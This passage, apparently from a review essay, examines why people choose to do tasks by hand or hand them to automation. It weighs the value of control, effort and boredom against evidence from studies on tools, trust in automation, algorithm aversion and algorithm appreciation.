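None of these participants had to give up anything to feel in control, so the ratings show that automation can weaken the feeling, but not what people would give up to keep it. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that feeling in control is enough to motivate people when the work is tiring. Students in the study charged weapons in a video game by tapping a key quickly, up to 30 times. Some choices gave them real control over how much tapping they had to do. Others offered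 two weapons that looked different but needed about the same amount of tapping. This illusory control did not reliably motivate students unless they had also experienced real control in the same game.

### Wanting a manual mode and taking the blame

People may be willing to let a machine act as long as they can overrule it. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) described investment and dating decisions to 841 people and asked them to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. In the investment scenario, each adviser either left the final say to the participant or moved the money automatically, and promised a return of 3% or 21%. Both having the final say and the benefits affected people's choices, and their relative importance depended on the setting. The decisions were imaginary, so participants lost no real returns by keeping the final say.

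In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people want a manual mode on an autonomous machine even when adding one costs more and the AI mode is more efficient. A machine can be more efficient on average and still fail in a case that a person could have handled, so this preference need not mean that people overrate themselves or value control for its own sake.

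The planner's invented figures show how much the option could be worth. The software produces a bad route 15% of the time. Suppose she would notice half of those and redraw them at her usual 92% success rate and her usual effort of 10:

$$0.075 \times (0.92 \times 100 - 10) \approx 6.2.$$

She would be right to give up at most about 6 units for a manual mode, minus whatever she loses by looking at the routes. If she never looks, the option is worth nothing to her.

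Having a manual mode could harm a user, because others may blame her for a result she had no real chance to influence. Arnestad and colleagues found that observers blame a person more for an AI system's mistake if a manual mode existed, even when she had no time to use it or was unable to, as can happen when a self-driving car crashes. They examined two possible reasons: observers see the person as more of a cause of the accident, and they more readily imagine what would have happened if she had taken over.

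### When the activity is part of who someone is

In an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2019), Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni describe six studies they ran on why consumers reject automated products. Among 2,431 American drivers, those who saw driving as an important part of their identity were more likely to own a car with a manual gearbox. This is only a correlation, and keen drivers may also think they change gear better than a machine does.

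In the study of fishing, the researchers described a rod that hooks fish automatically, even when nobody is holding it. Participants believed it would help them bring home more fish, but those who identified as serious anglers still rejected it. Overconfidence cannot explain this, since they expected the machine to do better. Rejecting the rod was not necessarily a mistake, because people who fish for the sake of fishing may value a larger catch less if a machine hauls it in.

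People objected to losing the skilled part of an activity rather than to automation in general. Those who imagined themselves as serious bakers resisted a machine that baked bread but were more open to one that only mixed the dough, a step the researchers had presented as a chore. Serious cyclists accepted an electric bicycle for commuting but not for sport. Likewise, a planner who takes pride in her routes might gladly let software look up addresses but still want to choose the order of the stops.

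How a product was described also mattered. In the last study, 402 business students read about an automatic cooking machine. The serious cooks among them liked it somewhat better when they read that the user cooked with the machine than when they read that the machine cooked for the user.

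## Experiments that set saving effort against keeping control

The third step in the argument about the planner is that people choose the automatic mode even when its result is no better. Their dislike of effort gives them a reason to do so, but they also want control. The experiments with card decks and bets on quiz answers couldn't show which motive is stronger, because people in them couldn't hand over any work. François Osiurak of the University of Lyon, who studies how people use tools, ran experiments with three colleagues in which people could save effort only by giving up control.

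### Doing a task or watching a tool do it

In Osiurak's four experiments, participants repeatedly chose between doing a task themselves and letting an automatic tool complete it. Both options took the same time. Doing it themselves meant either manual work, which required physical effort, or semi-automatic work, which required mental effort. The automatic tool spared them this effort, but they had to follow its progress step by step.

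Because the tool and manual work took equal time, people had no reason to choose the tool for its speed. They should still have chosen it if they followed what Osiurak calls the principle of least effort, and done the work themselves if they followed the principle of more control. They favored doing the work themselves, including when it was mental, which matters for the planner because drawing a route is mostly mental work. But the shift towards manual work disappeared when participants could do recreational tasks at the same time. Osiurak concluded that keeping control matters more to people than saving effort.

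"Manual-control bias" describes this preference but is not an established name for it. Whether the preference counts as a bias depends on the standard. If the standard is time, participants lost nothing by working, since the tool was no faster. They gave up only the chance to save some effort. If the standard is how they themselves weighed effort, they made a mistake only if they would have been better off watching the tool, and some may have disliked watching more than working.

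### The cost of watching

The effect of the recreational tasks suggests that boredom contributed to the original preference. Someone who has to follow a machine step by step can't rest or think about something else. On the opportunity-cost account of effort, watching takes effort even though it involves no visible work, because it ties up attention the person could use for something else.

Let $w$ be the cost of watching. Adding it to the planner's formula, along with the value of control $c$, she does better to press the button when

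$$p_A V - e_A - w > p_M V - e_M + c.$$

If the tool does the task as well as the person does, the terms with $V$ cancel. If using it also takes no effort apart from watching it, the condition becomes $e_M > c + w$, so she should use the tool when the effort it saves outweighs the value of control plus the unpleasantness of watching.

Control and boredom have the same effect in this formula, so a preference for manual work could come from either. Removing the need to watch might let researchers distinguish them. In this invented example, doing the task by hand takes 4 units of effort, and having something else to do reduces the burden of watching to zero.

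| What matters besides effort | Value of control | Cost of watching | Best choice when watching | Best choice with something else to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 5 | 0 | Manual | Manual |
| Boredom only | 0 | 5 | Manual | Automatic |
| Both | 3 | 3 | Manual | Automatic |

Osiurak reports that the shift towards manual work disappeared when people had a recreational task. This counts against the simplest version of Osiurak's conclusion, because people who cared only about control would have kept working by hand. It does not show that control was unimportant. Besides relieving boredom, the recreational task gave people something else to be in charge of, and it may have been enjoyable enough to make up for a loss of control. If boredom had been the only thing keeping people from the tool, they should have switched to it once the boredom was gone, because it still saved them effort,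 but Osiurak found only that they no longer shifted towards manual work.

There is separate evidence that people will work to avoid sitting idle. In the number-sorting experiment in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept choosing to exert effort even when it earned them no extra money. Some said afterwards that they did not want to wait for the next round with nothing to do, while others said they found the sorting interesting or wanted to stay in practice. The sorting may also have been so easy that participants hardly minded the effort. That could be true of many laboratory tasks, and if the work is light enough, even a slight dislike of watching will outweigh the effort.

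In an informal survey reported in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, people who had remotely controlled a robot to close a valve ranked four ways of sharing the work with automation by how much they enjoyed them. They ranked the fully automatic option last. Most enjoyed being in control. Some found it frustrating to watch the automation struggle, and some felt it was a waste of their time to be there when they couldn't intervene. More than half ranked first an option in which they controlled the robot and the system kept track of what they had accomplished, so they did want help from the automation as long as they were the ones moving the robot.

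The last complaint is hard to classify because a person who can't intervene has neither control nor a reason to pay attention, and she might be objecting to either lack. An experiment could separate the two by giving three groups the same automatic tool. The first group would have to watch it, the second would have to watch but could correct it at any step, and the third could leave it running and do as they liked. The chance to make corrections should draw many people to the tool if they mainly want control, but it should make little difference if they are mainly bored, unless there is plenty to correct.

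The shape-picking experiment described earlier largely avoids this problem. Delegating meant waiting only about two seconds, so boredom can hardly explain why participants did it so rarely. But picking a shape takes almost no work, so the experiment shows that people will give something up for control, but not how much effort they would make to keep it.

A wish for control can also be mistaken for a dislike of effort. *Action control costs in task selection* describes people's preference for actions whose effects are compatible with the movements that produce them. Pressing a left key to move something left would be an example. Such actions are easier to plan, so choosing them looks like saving effort. But people may also feel more in control when an effect matches their movement, and the paper acknowledges that this could explain the preference instead.

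### How much better the tool has to be

Osiurak, Navarro and Reynaud (2018), in *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology*, summarize earlier research as showing that people choose to have a task completed automatically only if this is much more effective than doing it manually. They suggest that people do this to avoid losing freedom.

They mean the freedom to decide how to do something. Someone who wants to cut a tomato can use anything sharp and solid enough, and a two-year-old can use a teaspoon as a hammer. Someone who uses a computer program has to follow the procedure its designer laid down, though she can still decide what to use the program for, such as storing notes in presentation software. Similarly, the planner who presses the button still decides that the van should make its deliveries, but no longer decides how to work out the order of the stops.

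A demand for a much faster tool could come from boredom as well, because a faster tool leaves less time to spend watching. Suppose a minute of working costs someone 2 units and a minute of watching costs her 3, and leave aside any other benefit of finishing early. If the manual task takes $t_M$ minutes and the tool takes $t_A$, she should choose the tool when

$$3t_A + c < 2t_M.$$

If she places no value on control, the tool has to finish in less than two thirds of the manual time, or under four minutes for a six-minute task. If control is worth 3 units to her, the limit falls to three minutes.

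Experimenters could try to separate the two explanations by varying the length of the task. If only boredom mattered, people would choose the tool when it took less than two thirds of the manual time, whether the task took six minutes or sixty. If control is also worth a fixed 3 units, the tool would have to take less than half the manual time for the six-minute task but less than 65% for the sixty-minute one, because the 3 units matter less when the tool saves more work. This test would fail if people valued control more in longer tasks, which is plausible because the control premium measured with dice and points grew with the stakes.

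In *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, Roy and colleagues (2019) observed that people preferred to work by hand even when this was too slow for impatience to explain the choice. They had 750 people play an online game with a simulated crane. When the automation left an inaccurate result, the player had to decide whether to try it again or continue by hand. They examined how this decision depended on the automation's accuracy and on its "controllability", meaning how easily and how far a person can change an automated result by hand.

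Players strongly preferred manual control overall, although it made them much slower. They preferred it even when the manual controls were very poor. When the manual controls were good, players' satisfaction with the automation stayed the same even when it was very inaccurate. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, add that players' decisions depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy it was to do the task themselves.

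Unlike the tool in Osiurak's experiments, this automation could fail, so players had a practical reason to avoid it. The strength of that reason depends on how much time and effort another attempt takes. Suppose an automated attempt takes 5 seconds and has a one-in-four chance of success, regardless of earlier results. A player then needs four attempts on average, or 20 seconds, which is quicker than a manual method that takes 30 seconds. But the player doesn't know in advance how many attempts will be needed, and has to check the result of each one. If the automation failed because of something about that particular task, it may fail every time.

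Moving the crane may also be the enjoyable part of a crane game, so players may have wanted to make the effort that automation would save them. A planner with forty addresses and a van waiting outside may be less inclined to do things the slow way for fun.

Some people want to do a task step by step so they can see when something goes wrong. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 20 people used two assistants for complicated software. One assistant did the whole task, while the other offered guidance and let users choose which steps to automate. When working on a spreadsheet, 13 of the 20 reported less control with the fully automatic assistant because they could not check its work as it went along and were unsure whether it was accurate. One person felt helpless and could not understand what had gone wrong. Nine people said the guided assistant's detailed instructions helped them verify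 the automation and reduce errors.

Those nine people wanted control partly to get a correct spreadsheet. They might willingly give it up if the automatic assistant were reliable or made its mistakes easy to find. Such an assistant would not satisfy someone who valued making the decisions for its own sake.

### Choosing among several degrees of automation

The guided assistant let people automate some steps and do others themselves. An experiment that offers only fully manual and fully automatic modes can't detect a preference for something in between. Someone who wants some help may choose manual because the only alternative is to automate everything, and the experimenter will record this as a preference for no automation.

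Engineers have long distinguished more than two modes. Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce a scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, at level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it performs a task if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Routing software that waits for a planner's approval before a van leaves is therefore only about halfway up the scale, even though it plans the whole route.

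In *Influence of human-machine interactions and task demand on automation selection and use*, Navarro, Heuveline and colleagues (2018) had people choose among four modes while doing three tasks like those of a recreational pilot. They could work without automation, have the automation warn them, act together with it, or delegate the function to it. Participants chose repeatedly, so the researchers could compare their choices with the predictions of different theories.

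People tended to choose the modes that offered the best interaction between person and machine, even over a more effective mode. They did not choose the most advanced automation most often. Theories about cooperation between people and machines predicted their choices better than theories about what the technology could do. This is evidence against the idea that people hand over as much work as they can. It is not evidence that they prefer to do everything by hand, because two of the four modes helped them without taking over the whole function.

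Preferences can also change with experience. Later experiments by members of the same group again offered four modes, from manual control to supervising the automation. The researchers varied how much experience people had with the modes beforehand and how long they used them, and both affected which modes people chose. The choices did not depend mainly on how well people thought each mode performed, how much work it seemed to involve, or how much they trusted and accepted it.

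This is a problem for both explanations. If people mainly wanted to save effort, how much work a mode seemed to involve should have predicted their choices well, and if they chose manual control mainly because they misjudged the automation, so should their view of its performance. A short experiment may partly measure habit, since a planner who has drawn routes by hand for ten years may keep doing so for a while whatever she thinks of the software.

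People who rely on a machine every day also differ in what they want from it. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, 12 people compared steering a robotic arm by joystick with using a camera-guided system that shared control with them. Shared control consistently performed better, but only six people preferred it. Five preferred the joystick, and one liked both.

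Those who preferred the joystick mentioned control and flexibility, and some found it more reliable when the automated system couldn't find a path or failed at a task. They also valued the practice, and several wanted to finish faster than the system. Those who preferred shared control said it reduced physical or mental effort, especially in repetitive tasks or when they were tired. It also helped with precise movements such as pouring, which some found hard to do by joystick. Effort probably matters more to people who have to pour every drink with a robotic arm than to students in a short experiment, yet nearly half of this group still chose the joystick.

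### Evidence that people use tools too readily

Other experiments found that people turned to a tool too soon, the opposite of a manual-control bias. In one pair of experiments, people moved toilet rolls from a dispenser to a container two meters away. They could carry two rolls at a time by hand or four at a time in a plastic tub. To use the tub, they first had to fetch it from 3.5 meters away in another direction, and they had to put it back at the end.

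Twenty people did the task both ways while the experimenters timed them. Another 20 then saw pictures of different numbers of rolls and had three seconds to choose how to move them. They made 120 choices and believed they would have to carry out 12 of them, picked at random. The walking distances in this table follow from the layout of the room.

| Rolls | Walking by hand | Walking with the tub | Quicker method when timed | Method people chose |
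|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 m | 18 m | By hand, by 10 seconds | By hand |
| 8 | 16 m | 22 m | By hand, by 6 seconds | No overall preference |
| 12 | 24 m | 26 m | No difference | Tub |
| 16 | 32 m | 30 m | Tub, by 6 seconds | Tub |
| 20 | 40 m | 34 m | Tub, by 10 seconds | Tub |
| 24 | 48 m | 38 m | Tub, by 16 seconds | Tub |

With eight rolls, everyone in the timed group was faster by hand, but 10 of the 20 people in the other group reliably preferred the tub. Seven preferred their hands, and three had no clear preference. With 12 rolls, people favored the tub although it saved no time.

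The timed group also imagined doing the task, pressing a key each time they imagined reaching a table. They imagined every walk as quicker than it was, especially the walks to fetch and return the tub. They were fairly realistic about the advantage of carrying four rolls at once but tended to overlook the time needed to get the tub. People who expected a chatbot to save them time on easy sums made the same kind of mistake.

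The participants had practiced only four times, and more experience might have corrected them. One of them worked in a shoe shop, where she had gradually learned to carry boxes by hand because the trolley took so much handling. She said she still thought the tub was better from four rolls up, but had adjusted her answers and chosen it only from eight, which was still too few for the tub to save time.

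Some people who chose the tub for eight rolls may have chosen well, because they may have found carrying two loads easier than carrying four, despite the longer walk. Unlike people who used the planner's button, those who used the tub still did the whole job themselves. They gave up no control, so a wish to keep it could not temper their optimism about the tool.

The same is true of the reminder experiments, in which people set more reminders than they should to earn the most points. A participant who sets a reminder decides where to put it and then carries out the action herself. At the success rates given earlier, using a reminder earns more on average than relying on memory only if a reminded item is worth more than about 6.3 points. Someone who uses reminders when those items are worth 5 points averages 4.8 points per item instead of 6, a loss of 1.2.

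A participant who wrongly thinks she would remember only half the items puts her point of indifference at about 5.2. To the experimenter, she appears to switch to reminders a full point too early, although she is making the best choice given what she believes. Such beliefs explain only part of the excess use of reminders. Payment reduces the excess, which suggests that some people set extra reminders to avoid effort and stop when doing so costs them enough.

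Drivers are often willing to hand over control for at least part of a journey. *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023) reports that drivers in a simulator handed control to the automation at some point in 129 of 172 runs, or 75%. They were less willing to do so in rain with light traffic. The 75% is the share of runs in which drivers used the automation, not the share of driving it did. There is also no sign that the drivers would have done better by keeping control, so the result does not show that they chose badly. It does make it difficult to claim that people generally prefer to do things by hand.

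### What decides which bias appears

The experiments differ in what people handed over and in what they had to do while the machine was working.

| Experiment | What people could hand over | What they did after handing it over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osiurak, no other activity | The whole task | Followed the tool step by step | Favored doing the task themselves |
| Osiurak, with recreational tasks | The whole task | Had the chance to do something enjoyable | No shift towards manual work |
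| Roy and colleagues | Moving a crane | Saw whether it needed another attempt | Favored slower manual control |
| Toilet rolls | Nothing | Carried the rolls in the tub | Chose the tub too early to save time |
| Reminders | Some of the remembering | Carried out the action themselves | Set too many reminders |
| Simulated driving | Control of the car | Stayed in the car | Handed over control in 75% of runs |

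People were most eager to use a tool when it lightened their own work and left them in charge of it, and most reluctant when it took the work away and left them waiting on the result. The experiments also differed in how reliable the tool was and how much effort it saved, so the table can't show which difference produced the results. Adding recreational tasks in Osiurak's experiments came closest to changing one circumstance at a time, and it was enough to remove the preference for manual work.

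The third step in the argument is therefore wrong as a general rule. People do not reliably choose the automatic mode when its result is no better, and they sometimes pass up one that would save them a lot of time. The opposite rule, that people put control before saving effort, does not hold in general either. It fits the experiments in which people had to watch a tool or put up with its failures, but not those in which they could do something else or remained in charge.

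The planner's situation is closer to the one with recreational tasks. Her software produces a route in a few seconds, so she has nothing to watch and can get on with other work. She might still draw the route herself because she wants to decide the order of the stops, though she would regain some of that control if she could move stops around afterwards. If the firm made her follow the software's choices one stop at a time to catch its mistakes, she would be in much the same position as Osiurak's participants when they had nothing else to do, and she might well prefer to draw the route herself.

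## Choosing between one's own work and a machine that can fail

The planner doesn't have to watch her software work, but about one in seven of its routes is bad. Some of her own are bad too. She doesn't know either error rate exactly, so she chooses a mode by comparing a guess about the software's with a guess about her own. Most research on choosing between oneself and an unreliable machine is about how people make this comparison, and what they do when told how the two actually compare.

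### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised at the University of Illinois, covers four experiments with the plant. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the procedure, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could easily switch at any time. One subsystem failed periodically in either mode. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the work by hand.

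People tended to choose automatic mode when they trusted the automation more than themselves, and manual mode when they trusted themselves more. Neither their trust rating nor their self-confidence rating was enough on its own to predict which mode they used, so researchers subtract self-confidence from trust and use the difference as a predictor.

The planner's formula shows why the difference matters. Let $T$ be her estimate of the software's chance of producing a good route and $S$ her estimate of her own. If she acts on these estimates, she will press the button when

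$$T - S > \frac{c - (e_M - e_A)}{V},$$

where $c$ is again the value of control, $e_M - e_A$ the effort saved and $V$ the value of a good route. If she cares only about the route, the right-hand side is zero and she uses whichever planner she thinks is better. With the earlier figures, the effort saved lets the software seem up to 10 percentage points worse than she is. If she also values control at 15, it has to seem more than 5 points better.

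Effort and control change how large the difference between trust and self-confidence has to be before a person uses the automation. Researchers cannot work out an individual's threshold from the ratings. Someone who rates her trust in the automation 7 out of 10 and her confidence in herself 6 does not necessarily think the automation is more likely to succeed. Researchers can show only that people with a larger difference use the automation more.

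Some participants mostly worked by hand, and others mostly used the automation. Once they had assigned a subsystem to one mode, they rarely changed it during the session, even after a failure. This was unexpected, because an earlier theory held that trust drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. But keeping the same mode may have been reasonable, because if a pump fails under either mode, its failure is little reason to switch.

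Victor Riley, who with Parasuraman defined misuse and disuse, ran similar experiments with students in the 1990s. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the students favored manual operation even when this was clearly not the best strategy. Patton (2023) reports in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that Riley's students used the automation less when they felt more confident. Riley also found that their confidence was a poor guide to their competence, and that how well they did by hand was unrelated to how much they used the automation.

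De Vries and colleagues found the same thing in a later experiment with a route-planning task, which Patton also describes. People who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely than good planners to use the automatic aid. Planners who overrate themselves have no reason to notice, since even a bad route usually gets the van to its destination.

Riley varied several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the results. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, workload and risk can all affect automation use, but that interactions among these factors and large differences between people make that use hard to predict.

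### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, list three errors that leave people in the wrong mode. A planner makes a recognition error when she has never noticed the button and so does not know she has a choice. She makes an appraisal error when she misjudges how well she or the software plans. She makes an intent error, which Beck and colleagues call an "action error", when she knowingly picks the worse option.

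In principle, researchers can easily tell the last two apart by giving people accurate figures for their own performance and the machine's, then checking whether they still choose the worse option. People who change their minds had misjudged how well they or the machine performed, while those who don't are either ignoring what they know or don't believe the figures.

People misjudge machines before they have used them. In one of the soldier-spotting studies, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the students that they would get help from the automated detector and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers. They warned everyone that the help was imperfect. On average, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides (93% correct) and the other person to make about 46 (77% correct).

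The 81% of students who chose their own answers over a far better detector had seen accurate figures for their own performance and the detector's. In another experiment, 67% of students chose to ignore the detector even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Students in the soldier-spotting studies stood to lose little money by choosing their own answers over those of a more accurate detector. They earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten trials picked at random. If a student had been wrong on 40 of the 200 slides and the detector on 20, for example, her own answers would earn her $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50. Choosing the detector also could not save her any work, because she had already judged every slide. These results are therefore evidence about pride, fairness and trust, but not about effort.

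The students' written reasons suggest that some of them were still making appraisal errors. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, a reason given by 9 people (17%) when the alternative was a machine and 24 (44%) when it was another person. Students therefore seem to have had fewer qualms about being paid for a machine's answers than for a stranger's.

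Dzindolet and colleagues report that showing people the detector's better results, after each slide or at the end, reduced disuse, so some of the original preference was a mistake about performance. The rest looks more like intent error, at least judged by coupons earned.

In 2009 Beck, Dzindolet and two colleagues tested whether people ignore a better machine because they are competing with it. They named this the John Henry effect, after the railroad worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. All participants learned how many errors the machine had made. Some then chose between the machine and themselves, and others chose between the machine and another person. Those who could choose themselves were more likely to reject a better machine and less likely to accept a worse one. Reluctance to use machines can therefore also keep people from relying on a bad one.

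Even a perfect machine does not eliminate these errors. Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, simulated soldiers' decisions about whether to fire. Some participants could rely on advice from a machine that never made mistakes, and correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 points. People with the machine made fewer errors than people without it. They were also faster when they chose correctly, but slower when they chose incorrectly. Laziness would probably have led to quick errors, so the slower responses suggest that people hesitated or tried to work out an answer the machine had already supplied. The number of points at stake made no significant difference.

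Dzindolet and colleagues argued that people work harder when the consequences are serious, and so use automation less. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems. Elsewhere in the same report, however, they predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse of automation in the coupon experiments. If people place a fixed value on effort and control, higher stakes should instead push them towards whichever mode they think is more accurate. Turning off a system in combat makes sense for a soldier who performs better than the system, or has good reason to think so.

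### When people see the machine's answer first

Students who saw the detector's verdict first had an error rate of 0.27 when it was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute these rates to automation bias, in which people use an automated answer instead of weighing the evidence themselves. In their view, people rely on a machine too much when it answers first and too little when they have already made their own decision.

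This explanation is attractive, but the figures need careful interpretation. The researchers calculated them from students' answers and confidence ratings using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two things apart, so they are not simple percentages of slides. An error rate of 0.27 means roughly that a student shown one slide with a soldier and one without would mix them up 27% of the time. Guessing would give an error rate of 0.5.

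The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so a higher error rate when it was wrong also does not mean that trusting it caused most of the errors. The table is only a rough approximation because it uses the error rates as shares of slides and applies the same rates to all three detectors.

| Detector's accuracy | Slides (of 200) it got wrong | Students' errors on those slides | Students' errors on the other slides | Students' total errors |
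|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 |
| 75% | 50 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 |

With the worst detector, students would have lost more by accepting wrong verdicts than by rejecting right ones. With the best detector, they would have made more than four times as many errors by rejecting right verdicts as by accepting wrong ones. They would have done better to copy that detector every time, since it made only 20 errors. So the same pair of error rates could come from people who should trust the machine less or from people who should trust it more.

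The comparison also does not show how often students would have been wrong on the same slides without help. If they would have made errors on 20% of slides, both among those the detector got right and among those it got wrong, then a wrong verdict raised their error rate by 7 points and a right one lowered it by 7, so both influenced them equally. If the detector tended to fail on slides that people also found hard, students would have made some of their errors on those slides without it.

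Finally, the students who saw the verdicts before answering and those who saw them afterwards were in separate studies and made different kinds of decision. The first group judged 200 slides one at a time and could use each verdict alongside other evidence. The second group made a single choice about whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their reward, and they could not combine the two. A student might sensibly use the detector as a hint on every slide and still want her reward to depend on her own answers. To test whether timing matters, experimenters would have to randomly assign people to see the verdicts before or after answering, then give both groups the same choice at the end.

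Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, studied 253 undergraduates in a simulation of airport security. She examined the decision to use an automated system and the decision to monitor it for errors as separate points at which people can go wrong.

### Whether harder work leads people to turn on the machine

If people use automation to save effort, they should use it more when the work is harder. When automation is always on, people do seem to rely on it more in difficult tasks. But Patton notes that the few studies in which people could turn it on or off themselves, including those by Riley and by Lee and Moray, found no effect of difficulty. One of these studies had only ten participants, so Patton ran three larger experiments to test whether difficulty has an effect.

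In the first, 150 students managed a warehouse on a screen. On one side, packages filled a truck over 19 to 29 seconds, and students then had three seconds to dispatch it. On the other side, they matched barcodes that were either easy or hard to tell apart. An automated alert could tell them when to dispatch the truck. In 15 trials, it missed one full truck and gave one false alarm. After trying the work with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block.

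Students did worse at both jobs with the harder barcodes. Correct matches fell from 93% to 81% and correctly timed dispatches from 63% to 57%. Students also rated their workload higher, but they did not turn on the alert significantly more often, with between 55% and 60% doing so in either condition. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand also hardly changed, so they may not have realized that the harder barcodes were making them worse at it.

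Students who never used the alert trusted it less and were more confident in themselves than those who used it. On average, though, students rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust in the alert on a ten-point scale, and more than half still turned it on. They may have done so to save effort, but the choice could also have been sensible, because a student with the alert on can still watch the truck and ignore a false alarm.

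Students who had first done the task by hand were more likely to choose the alert than those who had started with it. Their trust and self-confidence did not explain this. Patton suggests that adding the alert after manual work made its benefit more obvious. If so, a new planner who has to draw routes by hand in her first week might later use the software more, though we can't infer much about ten years of habit from a few minutes of manual work.

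The second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people each steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing theirs. At the start of each trial, they could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. The aid raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 43%.

Across all four levels, difficulty had no significant effect on use of the aid. When Patton compared only the extremes, people used it in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20. This difference was small but statistically significant, and comparing only the extremes makes a significant difference easier to find. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it. Some kept refusing it even though they got fewer than one in five answers right on their own.

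The third experiment used 2, 15 and 28 ships and had 86 participants after exclusions. This time the effect was large.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Difficulty rating without the aid (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

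Patton also wanted to know whether people respond to how hard a task is or how hard it feels. One group saw 2 ships before seeing 15, and the other saw 28 before seeing 15, which was meant to make 15 ships feel harder to the first group. But the groups rated the task about equally hard, and they did not differ significantly in how often they used the aid. The experiment therefore could not test whether perceived difficulty alone affects use of the aid.

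The remaining evidence on perceived difficulty is mixed. As the table shows, the ratings and the use of the aid both rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and then leveled off, and Patton concludes from such patterns that perceived workload influences use. But across individuals, the correlation between difficulty ratings and use was practically zero. In a statistical model that included all the factors, the number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use, but perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not. A safer conclusion is that people used the aid more when the task it helped with became much harder and when they felt less sure of themselves.

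They may have used the aid to get more answers right rather than to save effort, because adding ships makes the manual task more tiring (the planner's $e_M$ goes up) and also makes people worse at it ($p_M$ goes down). A participant who cared only about correct answers would have little use for the aid with 2 ships and a good reason to turn it on with 28. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to make the manual task more tiring without making people less accurate, or offer an aid that saved work but did not improve the result. People would also have to be able to hand over the work, whereas here they still had to steer the ship and choose an answer themselves.

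The difference between trust and self-confidence predicts use of automation in these experiments, but only weakly. In the third, its correlation with use was 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation between choices. Self-confidence alone correlated with use almost as strongly (−0.28), and trust alone much more weakly (0.12).

Studies also disagree about how much a machine's actual accuracy affects people's use of it. Patton cites experiments in which reliability did not affect how much automation people chose, but De Vries and colleagues found that people used the route-planning aid more when it was more reliable. Short (2026) supports the second result in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. In two experiments with 208 and 163 participants, both the reliability of a forecasting system and the kind of mistake it made changed how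 people used it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers, mostly in psychology and management, have separately studied whether people take advice from algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do in a business program, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

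Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This held for guesses about a stranger's weight and for forecasts of which songs would be popular.

Logg and colleagues also review older findings, which are mixed. In some, people relied on their friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and when they imagined themselves as patients, they were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation of an operation than a computer's. A general preference for or against algorithms would not easily explain the mixed findings.

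The two results may differ because of what participants had seen. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched the model make mistakes, whereas most of Logg and colleagues' participants had no such experience. High expectations, like those of the students who expected the soldier detector to be right 93% of the time, might explain why seeing mistakes matters. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect will welcome its advice at first but be disappointed by errors she would forgive in a colleague.

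Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate instead of someone else's. The planner faces this choice, so findings about whether people prefer software to a human adviser are weak evidence of whether she will use it in place of her own work. The same problem affects many summaries of the field, and Schaap and colleagues note that researchers now dispute that people are hesitant about algorithms by default.

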